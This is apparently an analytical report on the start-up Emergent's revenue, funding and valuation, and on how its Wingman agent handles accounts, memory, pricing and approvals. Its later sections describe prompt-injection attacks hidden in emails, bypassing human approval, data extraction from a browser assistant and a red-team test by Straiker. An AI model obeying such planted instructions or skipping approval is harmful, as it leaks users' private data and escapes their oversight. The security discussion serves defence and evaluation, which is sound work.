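Jain said that infrastructure costs, which for Emergent include its payments for AI models, often push the gross margins of AI companies "well below traditional SaaS benchmarks". A subscription-software company may keep 75 cents or more of each dollar after direct costs. If Emergent kept 40 cents, $100 million in revenue would leave $40 million for staff, research and marketing, compared with $75 million for the software company. According to Infinity Compliance, Jha told The Economic Times in February that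 gross margins were improving and that it cost less to win each customer. But a margin can improve and still be low, for example by rising from 10 to 20 percent.

For retention, Jain prefers a measure called net revenue retention:

Net revenue retention = what a group of customers pays now ÷ what the same group paid at the start

If 1,000 customers paid $55,000 in February and those who remained paid $44,000 in July, net revenue retention would be 80 percent over five months. The figure falls when customers leave and rises when remaining customers spend more. It excludes new customers, so a company can't hide departures by advertising more. Jain called net revenue retention "the most honest signal of product-market fit" because people can now switch between AI tools easily.

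In Outlook Business' *Revenue, Retention and Supernova Growth*, investors also put retention ahead of ARR. Ashish Kumar of the investment firm Fundamentum checks how many customers remain after one, three, six and twelve months. Anil Joshi of Unicorn Ventures considers retention of 30 to 50 percent healthy for AI products sold to consumers, and 20 percent good for those sold to businesses. These are low standards. If Emergent kept half of its 150,000 paying customers, it would need 75,000 new ones to replace the ones it lost, and at 20 percent it would need 120,000. A company can grow quickly this way for a while, but it has to keep finding people who haven't tried the product.

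Chirag Gupta of 8x Ventures spends more time on how often people use a product than on its ARR, because business customers tend to cut tools they rarely open. Emergent had between 1.5 million and 2 million monthly active users in July, about a fifth of everyone who had ever signed up. Most of those active users were not paying.

Pranav Pai of 3one4 Capital would go further and judge AI start-ups by annual contracted revenue, which counts only signed agreements. This suits companies that sell to large firms, but it would be a harsh test for Emergent, whose typical customer is a shop owner with a monthly plan. A company that sells monthly plans can be healthy with very little contracted revenue, as many gyms and streaming services are. Emergent's defenders have a point that the old measure fits the company badly, but that doesn't justify using its name for a different measure.

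Of the possible weaknesses in Emergent's revenue figure, customer concentration looks the least serious. Jain worries that an impressive run rate built on a handful of large contracts can collapse when one customer leaves. AskFuzz, an automated news summary that cites the Indian start-up site Inc42, says large companies provide less than 5 percent of Emergent's revenue. Even the power users probably number in the thousands and pay a few hundred dollars each, so losing any one of them would do little damage. Emergent would be in trouble only if many of them left at about the same time, for instance because a rival became cheaper or noticeably better.

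### The July figure

Emergent left all revenue figures out of its July funding release, including Jha's new run rate of $120 million, although it had put one in a headline five months earlier.

Revenue was 20 percent higher in July than in February, which supports the earlier figure, since revenue should have dropped if February had been a freak month. AskFuzz also reports that the run rate had risen by around 20 percent in a quarter, which puts it at about $100 million in the spring. The Economic Times article, published after 10 March, likewise gave monthly revenue as "currently" $8.3 million. Together these reports suggest that revenue stayed level for roughly two months after the February announcement and then began to grow again. However, all of this information comes from Emergent, so it shows that the company's account is consistent but can't prove that it is true.

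If Emergent's monthly revenue never fell below $8.3 million between February and July, and has stayed at $10 million since, the company will take in at least $111 million in the 12 months after its announcement, and the $100 million figure will have been a slight underestimate. That total depends on the second half of the period, and the app builder is too new to tell whether customers who joined in the rush of early 2026 will still be paying at the end of the 12 months.

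Customer numbers rose faster than revenue. The Next Web reports 200,000 paying customers in July, a third more than in February. Average spending per customer therefore fell from about $55 a month to $50. New customers may have started on the cheapest plan, or heavy users may have finished their projects and cut back. The agents may also have needed fewer attempts to get things right.

AskFuzz, again citing Inc42, also says that revenue and the number of paying users had both quadrupled since the previous funding round, which is harder to reconcile with the other figures. A quarter of $120 million is $30 million, but Emergent claimed $50 million on the day it announced that round. Investors usually agree terms some weeks before a company announces a deal, and Emergent's run rate may well have been about $30 million at that point. Inc42 may also have compared revenue over two longer periods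 instead of comparing run rates, or somebody may have rounded up generously. The published figures don't show which explanation is right.

AskFuzz also mentions growth of 15 to 20 percent a month, which probably refers to monthly active users, since it follows a count of them. It can't describe revenue since February, because even 15 percent a month would have taken the run rate to about $200 million by July.

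Emergent expects to reach a run rate of roughly $500 million within 12 to 15 months of the July round. That would require monthly revenue to grow 10 to 13 percent every month, compared with a little under 4 percent a month between February and July.

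## What did investors pay, and what has the company reported since?

Investors have put $230 million into Emergent, more than half of it in the July 2026 round, which valued the company at $1.5 billion. The valuation had risen fivefold since January and annualised revenue 2.4 times, so the July investors paid about twice as much for each dollar of annualised revenue.

### Four rounds and $230 million

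Start-ups usually call their first substantial round a seed round and give letters to the later ones.

| Round | Announced | Amount | Main investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | By September 2025 | $7 million | Y Combinator and Together Fund | Not published |
| Series A | 24 September 2025 | $23 million | Lightspeed (leader) | About $100 million, implied |
| Series B | 20 January 2026 | $70 million | Khosla Ventures and SoftBank Vision Fund 2 (joint leaders) | About $300 million |
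| Series C | 15 July 2026 | $130 million | Creaegis (leader) | $1.5 billion |

The four amounts add up exactly to the total that Emergent reports:

$7 million + $23 million + $70 million + $130 million = $230 million

Entrepreneur names the two seed investors. The September valuation of around $100 million is an estimate based on SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Emergent triples valuation in $70M funding round* (2026), since the valuation tripled to $300 million. Rajan (2026), in *Emergent nears $200-mn raise at $1.5-bn valuation*, counts the July deal as Emergent's fifth round, not its fourth. The extra round may be an early investment that other accounts include in the seed money.

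Accounts of who led the July round also differ slightly. Emergent (2026) says Creaegis led it, and Sentinel Global and MNI Ventures – Claypond Capital co-led. Axios credits Creaegis and Claypond. According to Venture Intelligence's *AI coding startup Emergent raises $130-M from Creaegis, Sentinel Global, Manipal Group*, MNI and Claypond are investment firms of the Manipal Group, an Indian business best known for its hospitals and universities. Khosla Ventures, SoftBank, Lightspeed and Y Combinator invested again. Emergent still lists Prosus and Together Fund as backers, but not as participants in the July round.

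SoftBank jointly led the January round and joined the July round without leading it. Nobody has published how much it invested either time. The $70 million raised in January came from six investors, though the title of *Latham Advises SoftBank Group on Emergent’s US$70 Million Series B* (2026), a notice from SoftBank's law firm, Latham & Watkins, could be read to mean that SoftBank supplied all of it. SoftBank's share was under $35 million if the two leaders invested equal amounts, but they may not have.

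### How much of the company investors bought

A post-money valuation is the value put on a company in a funding round, counting the new money. It gives the share that the new investors receive:

Share sold = new money ÷ post-money valuation

January: $70 million ÷ $300 million = 23.3 percent

July: $130 million ÷ $1,500 million = 8.7 percent

Claw Times, citing Moneycontrol, describes both valuations as post-money. Emergent raised nearly twice as much in July as in January, but sold a stake only slightly more than a third as large. For comparison, another Claw Times article reported that Sarvam, an Indian language model developer, was in talks in the spring to raise over $300 million at the same $1.5 billion valuation. If that valuation was also post-money, Sarvam would have had to sell at least a fifth of the company.

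Earlier investors gained slightly less than the fivefold rise in valuation suggests, because $130 million of the $1.5 billion was cash from the new investors. Without it, Emergent was worth $1.37 billion, or 4.6 times the January figure. The shares sold for $70 million in January were therefore worth about $320 million on paper in July, but investors can't spend that gain until someone buys their shares or the company goes public.

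A $1.5 billion valuation also doesn't mean that anyone would pay $1.5 billion for the whole company. Venture investors normally buy preferred shares, which, if the company is sold cheaply, let them take their money back before the founders and staff receive anything. If Emergent later sold for $300 million, an ordinary 8.7 percent stake would bring in $26 million, but on standard preferred terms the July investors could recover their full $130 million. Emergent has not published its terms. If they include this protection, the July investors took less risk than the valuation implies, and the valuation overstates what the founders' ordinary shares are worth.

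### From $250 million to $130 million

Moneycontrol reported on the July round three months early and gave a much larger amount than Emergent eventually raised. According to Paul's (2026) summary in *Vibe coding platform Emergent to raise $250 mn, become unicorn*, Moneycontrol reported on 9 April that Emergent was in talks to raise $200 million to $250 million from Creaegis and others at a $1.5 billion valuation. Claw Times wrote that Moneycontrol had three sources and that it was not settled whether Creaegis would lead alone or bring in new investors. Claw Times later linked the deal to Premji Invest, which manages money for Azim Premji, the former chairman of the Indian technology company Wipro.

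By 5 June the expected amount was about $200 million. According to Rajan's summary, a second Moneycontrol report said Creaegis would invest alongside Claypond and Amazon. Six weeks later Emergent announced $130 million. Neither Amazon nor Premji Invest was on its list of investors.

The valuation never moved, so the smaller amount was good for existing shareholders:

| Amount raised | Share sold at $1.5 billion post-money | Value of Emergent before the new money |
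|---|---|---|
| $250 million (top of the April range) | 16.7 percent | $1.25 billion |
| $200 million (June report) | 13.3 percent | $1.30 billion |
| $130 million (announced in July) | 8.7 percent | $1.37 billion |

Each share cost about 5 percent more than it would have on the June terms. If investors had lost confidence in Emergent, the price would probably have fallen along with the amount.

Emergent has not explained the missing $70 million. Moneycontrol correctly reported the valuation and the participation of Creaegis and Claypond, so its sources evidently knew about the negotiations, and the amount probably changed late. Amazon may have dropped out, or Emergent may have decided that it needed less cash. The higher totals could also have included shares that early investors planned to sell to new ones, which would not have brought the company any money. There is too little evidence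 to attribute the whole $70 million to Amazon, because no report says how much Amazon meant to invest, and the June report didn't mention Sentinel Global, which took part.

Creaegis, a private equity firm, could hardly have filled the gap alone. F4 Fund, which keeps a database of investors, says Creaegis planned to invest $25 million to $40 million in each company from its first fund and averages about $55 million in Series C rounds. If Creaegis had invested $55 million, a $200 million round would have needed another $145 million from other investors, compared with $75 million for the round Emergent announced.

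If Amazon had invested in Emergent, some of the money would have come back to Amazon as payment for computing, because Emergent runs its production AI work through AWS. Such deals are common in AI, and they make it harder to tell whether an investor is backing a company or subsidising a customer.

Emergent also said in its July release that its valuation had risen fivefold "in just four months", although it announced the two rounds almost six months apart. It may have measured the time between the dates when investors agreed to each round's terms. The April report suggests that investors were considering the $1.5 billion valuation less than three months after the January announcement.

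### Six times revenue, then twelve and a half

Investors often compare young software companies by dividing valuation by annualised revenue. For Emergent the results are:

January: $300 million ÷ $50 million = 6

July: $1,500 million ÷ $120 million = 12.5

The September round valued Emergent at about 6.7 times its run rate, so investors paid a much higher multiple in July than they had before. If they had paid six times the run rate again, Emergent would have been worth $720 million. The other $780 million of the July valuation came from investors paying more for each dollar of revenue.

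The increase in the multiple looks less abrupt if the run rate was nearer $30 million when Emergent settled the January terms. The multiple would then have risen from 10 to 15 by April, when the $1.5 billion figure first appeared and the run rate was about $100 million.

In hindsight, the January investors also got a bargain. Four weeks after their round, Emergent announced the $100 million run rate, so they had invested at a valuation of only three times annualised revenue. That would have given other investors good reason to approach Emergent quickly and offer more.

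The $1.5 billion valuation works out to $7,500 for each of the 200,000 paying customers Emergent had in July. The average customer was spending about $600 a year, so the valuation equals twelve and a half years of revenue from each, before costs. Few customers of an app builder will stay that long, so the price makes sense only if Emergent finds many more customers or sells much more to the ones it has.

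Emergent expects to do this quickly. A $1.5 billion valuation would be only three times its target run rate of $500 million. The table below gives possible valuations in October 2027, the latest date for meeting that target.

| Run rate in October 2027 | Valuation at 6 times | Valuation at 12.5 times |
|---|---|---|
| $120 million (no growth) | $720 million | $1.5 billion |
| $207 million (growth at the February–July pace) | $1.24 billion | $2.6 billion |
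| $500 million (Emergent's target) | $3 billion | $6.25 billion |

The July investors would make a large gain if Emergent hit its target, even if its valuation fell back to six times revenue. If the run rate instead kept growing at its February–July pace, they would lose about a sixth of their money on paper at that multiple. They would break even once the run rate reached $250 million, which would take about 20 months at that pace. These estimates rely on Emergent's self-reported run rate, which could fall if heavy users finish their projects.

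Revenue multiples also leave out the cost of AI models. The July price was about 17 times Emergent's annualised gross profit if the company keeps 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after direct costs, or 31 times if it keeps 40 cents. Venture Intelligence puts the latest published profit at 0.32 crore rupees after tax (under $40,000), but that figure predates sales of the app builder.

When Emergent raised its January round, analysts quoted in Outlook Business' *Emergent Raises $70Mn from Khosla Ventures & SoftBank Vision Fund 2* said lasting growth would depend on keeping users, standing out from rivals and taking on more complex work for large companies. Emergent has largely pursued small businesses instead. Creaegis evidently approves, as its managing partner, Prakash Parthasarathy, said in the July release that small businesses have "a historic moment to build, automate, and operate using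 autonomous platforms". Small businesses far outnumber large ones, but each spends little and can cancel easily, so investors who pay a high price for Emergent are betting that these customers will stay.

### After the July round

In the spring, Manav Garg of Together Fund defended Emergent's growth but questioned its use of "ARR". He joined the board in June, reportedly as executive chairman. An executive chairman runs the board and helps manage the company, so this would be a bigger job than an investor's usual board seat. Emergent's July and November releases don't mention the appointment, and both quote Mukund Jha as chief executive.

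Emergent had about 200 employees in July, 95 percent of them in India, according to Outlook Business. Its revenue run rate works out to $600,000 per employee, which is very high for a business with most of its staff in India, though much of the money goes to AI suppliers. Jha planned to double the technical team within six to eight months, or by mid-January to mid-March 2027. Emergent has not said how large that team was.

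The company also plans to spend the new money on research, product development and sales to small and medium-sized businesses. Those businesses already supply about 70 percent of revenue, or $84 million of the $120 million run rate, and Sacra reports that they make up nearly 40 percent of users. If both figures are right, they bring in about three and a half times as much revenue per user as other customers, which is a good commercial reason to focus on them.

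Jha told Jackson (2026), in *Meet the man behind the Saas-Pocalypse*, that Emergent had expected its app builder to attract project managers, software architects and senior engineers. Most users turned out to be people running businesses, who knew what they wanted but had no engineers to build it. Jha now wants Emergent to become an "AI partner" that helps such firms run their businesses as well as writing their software.

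Soon after the July round closed, Jha also spoke to The Stack, a technology news site, about supporting apps after customers have built them and who should be responsible for their security. Support could matter a great deal to investors, because a shop that pays every month for software maintenance is a steadier source of income than one that buys credits for a single project.

On 2 November Emergent announced the winners of its VibeCon contest, for which about 2,000 people had applied for 175 places. The $10,000 first prize went to Manceps, a tool that helps independent dispatchers and small trucking fleets find trucks and match them with loads, which they often do by phone and spreadsheet. Its two makers also won an interview with Y Combinator, which owns part of Emergent and supplied one of the judges. The announcement includes no revenue figure to compare with July's.

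Neither release gives user or revenue figures for Wingman, and Jackson's interview about Emergent's plans doesn't mention it. Investors can't have originally based the company's $1.5 billion valuation on Wingman's sales, because Moneycontrol reported that valuation six days before Wingman launched.

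## How does Wingman carry out a task?

Wingman works through its user's existing accounts. The user sends a request in WhatsApp, Telegram or iMessage. Wingman then reads and makes changes in the user's email, calendar and business software, and replies in the same chat. It runs in the cloud, so it can keep working while the user's phone is off. Emergent has described Wingman's abilities in some detail but has not published how often it completes tasks correctly.

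### Chat, schedules and incoming email

Wingman starts at once on a request for a single job, such as moving a meeting to Thursday. It also accepts two kinds of standing instruction. The first is a schedule. If the user asks for a summary of the day's meetings at 7:30 every weekday, Wingman saves the schedule and starts by itself at that time. The second is what Emergent calls an event trigger, which starts the work when something happens in a connected account, usually when an email arrives.

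A program can detect new email by checking a Gmail mailbox every few minutes or by receiving an alert from Google whenever the mailbox changes. Emergent uses these alerts in apps that customers make with its app builder, and Wingman may well use them too.

### Signing in without handing over a password

Wingman can do little until the user connects it to other accounts. In April Emergent listed Gmail, Outlook, Google Calendar, Slack, GitHub and customer relationship management systems (CRMs), where firms keep their contacts and sales records. At the end of May, Emergent's product page, *Wingman*, named two popular CRMs, HubSpot and Salesforce, and added LinkedIn, X and Notion. The page gives the number of connections as "30+" in one place and "300+" in another. Perhaps about 30 are built in and the rest come through Emergent's integration hub.

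Most of these connections use OAuth, a standard that lets one service act inside another without learning the user's password. With Gmail, it works like this:

1. Wingman sends the user to Google's own sign-in page. The user types the password there, so Wingman never sees it.
2. Google lists the permissions Wingman wants, such as reading or sending email, and the user accepts or refuses.
3. If the user accepts, Google gives Wingman an access token, a long string of characters that works only for those permissions.
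4. Wingman includes the token with every request it makes to Gmail, and Google rejects anything the permissions don't cover.
5. The token expires after about an hour. Wingman uses a second token to get a new one, which lets it work overnight without asking the user to sign in again.

A user can disconnect Gmail in Wingman, which Emergent says takes one tap, or remove Wingman in Google's account settings. Google then stops accepting Wingman's tokens, but the user's password and other apps still work. Disconnecting doesn't erase Gmail data that Wingman has already saved.

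OAuth's limits are also rather broad. Permission to read email normally covers the whole mailbox, including payslips and letters from a doctor. Gmail has no permission for drafts alone, so an outside program that can save a draft can also send it. If Wingman waits for approval before sending an email, it does so because of Emergent's rules, and Google would not stop it from sending without approval. Emergent says Wingman asks only for "the permissions a real assistant would need", but a real assistant could need nearly all of them.

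For some services, the user may have to supply an API key, a secret code that identifies an account to other programs. A key often gives wider access than an OAuth token and may work until someone cancels it. Emergent promised "No API keys" at launch, but by the end of May it was telling customers they would sign in "via OAuth or API keys". Signing in is still much easier than connecting Gmail to an app made with the app builder, which requires the customer to get an ID and a secret from Google's developer console.

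### From request to reply

Agents like Wingman generally work in a loop. The program sends an AI model the user's request, some background and a list of available tools, such as searching Gmail or creating a calendar event. The model picks a tool and fills in the details. The program carries out that step and sends the result back to the model, which picks the next step. To move a meeting, the model might check the calendar, find a free hour, change the event and write a reply to the user.

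The model only proposes each step, so the program can block a bad one or ask the user first. *Red-Teaming Wingman Before a Single User Touched It*, an account by Straiker, a security firm that Emergent hired, describes Wingman similarly. It adds that Wingman can run code in a sandbox, a sealed-off workspace where a mistake should do no damage elsewhere. For example, an agent could run code there to add up a column of sales figures, which a language model may get wrong without running code.

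The agent also has to decide when it has finished. If it stops too early, it may tell its user that a job is done when it isn't. *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* says that when a user sets a goal for Hermes Agent, another personal agent, a separate model judges whether the agent has met the goal and, if not, sends it back to work until it reaches a maximum number of turns. Emergent has not said how Wingman decides.

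### What Wingman remembers

Emergent describes three kinds of memory. Short-term context covers the current task, so if the user asks for a meeting with a customer and then writes "make it an hour", Wingman can apply the change to that meeting. Saved preferences and routines last longer, such as a preference for short emails or the time of the morning summary. Wingman can also recall facts from earlier sessions, such as a price the user mentioned last month.

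Emergent has not explained how it stores any of this, but Wingman could work as other agents do. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, keeps its memory in text files. According to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, one file holds information about the user, another describes the agent, and a third contains rules for its behaviour. Hermes Agent can also search a database of past conversations.

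An agent that reads a short file before every task will apply the preferences in it each time, but the file can't hold everything. A database can hold years of conversation, but the agent has to search it for the relevant message. If a customer changed their order in March and the agent finds only the February message, it will treat the old order as current.

A user can run several Wingman agents at once and give each an area of work. In Emergent's example, one manages the calendar, another runs social media and a third handles sales. Each agent then has fewer instructions to follow and fewer irrelevant messages to read, but agents whose work overlaps need to share information. If the calendar agent moves a sales call, the sales agent needs the new time. It could get that by checking the shared calendar before each job, but a preference the user mentions to one agent may not reach the others.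 Emergent has not said whether its agents share a memory.

### A day at a small sales firm

Suppose a three-person firm sells coffee machines to offices. Its owner wants a briefing each morning, research before each sales call and a draft email afterwards. Emergent says Wingman can do all these jobs. The table shows what each would probably involve.

| Step | What starts it | Wingman reads | Wingman writes | Wingman remembers |
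|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up | The owner's message in WhatsApp | The instructions | A reply in the chat | The schedule, and that the owner likes short emails |
| Morning briefing | The clock, at 7:30 | The calendar and overnight email | A summary in the chat | What it has already reported |
| Research before a call | The clock, an hour before the call | The calendar entry, CRM notes, old emails and the web | A company profile in the chat | Useful facts about the customer |
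| Follow-up | The owner's message after the call | That message and earlier emails | A draft in Gmail and a note of the call in the CRM | What the firm promised, and by when |

On the first evening, the owner connects Gmail, Google Calendar and HubSpot and explains the routine in a few sentences. The owner could assign the briefing to one agent and the sales work to another, but a firm this small might find a single agent easier to manage.

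At 7:30 the next morning, Wingman reports two calls and an overnight email from a customer whose machine is leaking. The owner can't tell from this summary whether Wingman left out an email, so checking the inbox as well would be sensible for the first week or two.

The first call is with an accountancy firm. An hour before, Wingman looks up the firm's name in HubSpot, finds an enquiry from last year and searches the web for the firm's size and offices. Many companies have similar names, so Wingman could easily describe the wrong one. A profile with links to its sources would let the owner check in a few seconds.

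The follow-up depends on information that Wingman may not have. Emergent says Wingman can draft a personal email after every meeting, but doesn't explain how it learns what people said. None of the connections Emergent names records calls. Unless the owner's firm has another tool for that, the owner has to message Wingman that the customer wants two machines and a quote by Friday. Wingman can then write a polite email, add the call to HubSpot and remind the owner about the quote on Thursday. If the owner sends nothing, Wingman has only the calendar entry and old emails to work from, and any draft will be vague or partly made up.

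The owner then reads the draft, corrects the price and sends it. Emergent says Wingman asks before taking important actions but can log activity in a CRM automatically. A wrong note in HubSpot could therefore go unnoticed until Wingman repeats it as fact before the next call.

### What the firm would pay

In May 2026 Emergent gave new users a few free credits, then charged $1 for a first month with 100 credits. It said that light tasks such as a daily brief use 1 to 2 credits and that research uses 3 to 5. A month with a briefing every day and ten research tasks would therefore cost:

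30 briefings × 1 to 2 credits = 30 to 60 credits

10 research tasks × 3 to 5 credits = 30 to 50 credits

Total = 60 to 110 credits

The first month's allowance would probably be enough, but the firm could run out a few days early. Emergent has not published a rate for follow-up emails. If they count as light tasks, ten would add 10 to 20 credits and bring the total to between 70 and 130. Emergent also advertises "unlimited tasks" on the same plan, which can only mean that customers can run as many tasks as their credits cover.

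The May product page has no price for the second month. That price is probably $20, which is what the app builder charges for a plan with the same name (Standard) and the same 100 credits as Wingman's. AI News (2026) gave prices of $20 and $200 a month in its report on Wingman's launch, but seems to have taken them from the app builder. If the price is $20, a credit would cost 20 cents after the first month, up from 1 cent. A briefing would cost 20 to 40 cents, and research before a call 60 cents to $1.

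Ten research tasks is also a low number for a firm that lives by selling. With two calls on each of 22 working days, it would need 44 research tasks and 44 follow-ups:

| Task | Number in a month | Credits | Cost at 20 cents a credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing | 22 | 22 to 44 | $4.40 to $8.80 |
| Research | 44 | 132 to 220 | $26.40 to $44.00 |
| Follow-up | 44 | 44 to 88 | $8.80 to $17.60 |
| Total | 110 | 198 to 352 | $39.60 to $70.40 |

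Even $70 is little compared with the wages of a part-time assistant. The time the owner spends checking Wingman's work could easily cost more.

Event triggers could make the bill much higher. If Wingman used one credit to read each incoming email, a mailbox that receives 50 a day would use 100 credits in two days. Emergent has not published a rate for this or said whether it charges for Wingman's failed attempts, as it does for the app builder's. If Wingman and the app builder share a credit balance, hosting a single app would leave half of the monthly credits for Wingman.

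### What Emergent has shown

Straiker's security test is the strongest evidence that Wingman's main parts work together. Before the launch, Straiker set up two mock organisations with realistic data and live connections, then traced Wingman's actions from the content it read to the changes it made in other accounts. The test also covered scheduled jobs. But Emergent commissioned the test to find security holes, and Straiker did not publish how often Wingman completed ordinary work correctly.

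No independent test of Wingman on everyday tasks has surfaced. SiliconANGLE wrote at the launch that Wingman could book flights and prepare people for meetings, but didn't report trying either. AI News doubted that Wingman's "creations" could match the work of experienced developers. That criticism is about software made with the app builder, so it is little help in judging how well Wingman handles tasks such as summarising an inbox.

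Emergent's own examples mostly describe what a user might do. In the launch post, Emergent invites a business founder to "imagine waking up" to a sorted inbox. The customer quotations on the product page are more useful. A content creator receives AI news from Wingman every morning and can publish a video on it the same day. Another customer replaced a human assistant who was "slow, inconsistent, and too expensive". Scheduled summaries evidently work well enough for some people to rely on them. However, Emergent chose these quotations, and none of them mentions research before a sales call, drafted follow-ups or a CRM.

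The coffee-machine firm could use a success rate to judge how much checking to do. Its busy month includes 110 tasks. If Wingman got 98 percent right, the owner would have about two mistakes to catch, but at 90 percent there would be 11.

Emergent has not named the AI models behind Wingman either, but Claude is the most likely. Anthropic says Emergent spent two weeks restructuring the app builder's agents around Claude, and Emergent says Wingman applies the same engineering. Emergent also runs its production AI work on Anthropic's platform at AWS. The choice of model matters to customers because the company that runs it processes the text of their emails.

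### Changes since the launch

Emergent introduced Wingman in April as an assistant for everyone. By the end of May, the company was selling it mainly as an assistant for running a small business, with a published introductory price and the option of API keys. Emergent also listed more connections, but these may not be new features, since Straiker says Wingman already worked with Notion and Google Drive when Straiker tested it before launch.

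In April, Emergent called Wingman its "latest product" in the standard company profile at the end of its press release. By November, it had dropped that mention. Emergent has not announced that it is withdrawing Wingman, and it may have written the later profile to suit a release about a software-building contest.

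## When does Wingman ask permission, and how secure is it?

Emergent says Wingman does routine tasks by itself and asks first when a task is consequential. It calls the line between the two a trust boundary. The rule is easy to apply to Emergent's examples but much harder with everyday email. Wingman also has to follow the rule when an outsider tries to trick it. Emergent hired Straiker to test that in April 2026, and Straiker has published what it tried but not how often it succeeded.

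### The trust boundary

In its launch post, Emergent says Wingman will put together a research summary or schedule a recurring meeting without asking, but will wait for approval before it sends a message to a large group, changes important data or deletes records. Emergent seems to have considered how many people a mistake would affect and how hard it would be to undo. The owner of the coffee-machine firm can ignore a bad summary but may not be able to recover a deleted customer record.

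By late May, Emergent was promising on its product page that "nothing happens that you didn't approve". That can't be literally true if Wingman does some tasks automatically. Emergent may count connecting an account or setting up a schedule as approval for everything that follows, but most people would understand the sentence differently. Emergent says on the same page that Wingman asks before "sending or changing anything important", which is closer to the original rule.

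Some other agents let the user choose how often to be asked for permission. Anthropic offers three settings for Claude in Chrome, an agent that works in a web browser. On the strictest, Claude asks before every action. On the middle setting, it keeps working, checks each action for safety, blocks any it judges unsafe and asks when it needs to. On the loosest, it never asks, and nothing checks its actions automatically.

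Wingman's trust boundary most resembles the middle setting, but Emergent doesn't describe a switch to change it. A user could tell Wingman in the chat to ask before emailing any customer, and Wingman would probably save that as a preference. The preference would work only if the AI model applied it, while a switch in the surrounding software could require permission regardless.

### Three harder cases

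Suppose Wingman is about to email a quote to one important client of the coffee-machine firm. Under the launch wording, it could send the email without asking, because one person is not a large group. But a wrong price could cost the firm more than a dull newsletter sent to 500 people.

Straiker says its test led to tighter confirmation on "external sends", which suggests that Wingman asks before any email leaves the firm. That seems to conflict with Emergent's launch post, which advertises sales outreach "while you sleep", when the owner can't approve anything. Wingman might prepare drafts overnight or ask the owner to approve a whole batch in the evening, but Emergent doesn't say which.

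A calendar change that looks harmless can reveal confidential information. Suppose the firm has a weekly meeting to plan its sale to the accountancy firm, and the event's description includes the lowest price it would accept. The owner asks Wingman to invite the accountancy firm's office manager to this week's meeting. Once Wingman sends the invitation, the manager can read the description. Wingman has deleted nothing and messaged no large group. To catch the problem, it would have to recognize that the guest works for the customer and check the description for anything the customer shouldn't see. Straiker says Emergent also tightened confirmation for granting permissions. A strict version of that rule would cover outside guests, since an invitation gives them access to information.

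Small actions can also add up. One email announcing a price rise to 200 customers clearly needs approval, but 200 separate emails would reach the same people. Correcting one phone number in HubSpot is trivial, but 200 wrong corrections could ruin the customer list. A program that checks one action at a time would let all the separate emails and corrections through. To catch them, it would have to count similar actions and stop at, say, the tenth in an hour. Emergent has not published any such limits.

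### How approval can fail

Approval only helps if Wingman asks for it. A rule about deletion is fairly easy to enforce because software can recognise a delete command. A rule about "important data" is much vaguer. HubSpot doesn't mark which phone numbers matter, so something has to make that judgment. If the AI model does, the same model that made a mistake also determines whether it gets flagged.

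*Threat Modeling a Connected Agent* (Pidathala, 2026), Straiker's technical account of the test, argues that a separate control layer in the surrounding software should make this decision instead of the model. Its list of sensitive actions is also much longer than the one in Emergent's launch post. It adds running code, posting in public, creating recurring tasks and giving anyone new access.

Approval also fails when the user says yes without reading. In its busy month of 44 sales calls, the coffee-machine firm would have 44 follow-up emails and 44 CRM notes. If Wingman asked about each one, the owner would get 88 requests, or a manageable four per working day. A firm that sends 50 sales emails a day would need 25 minutes a day to read the requests properly, at 30 seconds each. After a week of finding nothing wrong, most people would probably start tapping yes without reading.

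Asking permission for every action can therefore be less safe than it sounds, so Emergent's plan to interrupt people only for consequential actions makes sense if Wingman correctly identifies them.

The wording of the request matters too. *User confirmation*, a guide to business agents from another company, Workato, warns that AI models can fill in details that are plausible but wrong, so Workato's agents show the user the exact values before they act. The coffee-machine firm's owner could spot a wrong price in "Send Priya a quote for two machines at $1,900 each?" but not in "Send the quote to Priya?" Wingman's users see its requests in a messaging app, often on a phone, where a long email or a table of changes is awkward to check.

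An attacker may also be able to bypass the approval step, so that the user never sees a request to refuse. Trail of Bits, a security firm, got past human approval in three agent platforms and ran its own commands on them.

### Instructions hidden in an email

Prompt injection is text hidden in an email, page or file that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* describes the simplest case, in which an agent receives an email and acts on it as though the agent's owner had written it.

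An ordinary email program only displays messages, but an AI model can also follow instructions in them. The model receives both its owner's request and a stranger's email as text, and must determine from context which to follow. It usually does this correctly, but one mistake is enough for an attack to succeed.

Wingman is exposed because it reads messages from strangers, can see private information and can also send information out. Sophos, another security company, calls this combination by its common name, the "lethal trifecta". An agent that could read email but not send or post anything might still write a misleading summary, but leaking a customer list would be much harder. Emergent can't solve the problem by removing Wingman's ability to send, because the agent would lose much of its value.

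Wingman is already signed in, so the attacker doesn't need the owner's password and may need only their email address. If the owner has told Wingman to act on incoming email, the hostile message could trigger the job, possibly at night. SiliconANGLE reported at the launch that Wingman runs with "very little human oversight".

Filters that look for suspicious wording offer only limited protection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks con artists use on people. Pidathala likewise reports that the most effective attacks in the Wingman test looked like ordinary office work. A filter may miss a fake audit checklist because its wording can match that of a real one.

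Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, sorted about 92.5 percent of inputs correctly on its maker's own benchmark, in a result cited in 2025. The errors included both attacks it missed and harmless text it flagged. This rate covers only the filter, and an agent may have other defences behind it. Trail of Bits tested a complete product, Perplexity's Comet browser assistant, and found four techniques that could extract private Gmail data. The assistant does much the same sort of reading as Wingman, but the number of techniques doesn't show how often each one works.

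Even a very good filter has trouble with an attacker who keeps trying. If every attempt has the same, independent chance of being caught, then:

Chance that at least one attempt gets through = 1 − (share caught)ⁿ

Here n is the number of attempts. A filter that catches 95 percent of attacks would let at least one of 20 through 64 percent of the time. If it catches 99 percent, the chance is still 18 percent. Real attackers can do better because they change their approach after each failure. Sophos says such adaptive attacks consistently get past filters and similar defences.

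Researchers have proposed designs that don't rely on spotting the attack. In Dual LLM, one model reads untrusted text but has no tools, and a second model has the tools but never sees that text. Another design, CaMeL, sets the plan from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted, and tracks where each piece of data came from. Sophos calls both promising but says no mainstream agent framework has adopted them. Both designs make an agent less flexible. If the owner tells Wingman to "do whatever Priya asks in her email", it can't make a plan until it has read the email.

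### What Straiker tested

Straiker's testers gave Wingman ordinary user requests, such as checking the inbox, preparing for a meeting or clearing overdue work before a holiday. They also acted as the attacker, planting hostile text in material that Wingman might read while carrying out these requests, including emails, shared documents, calendar invitations and social media messages.

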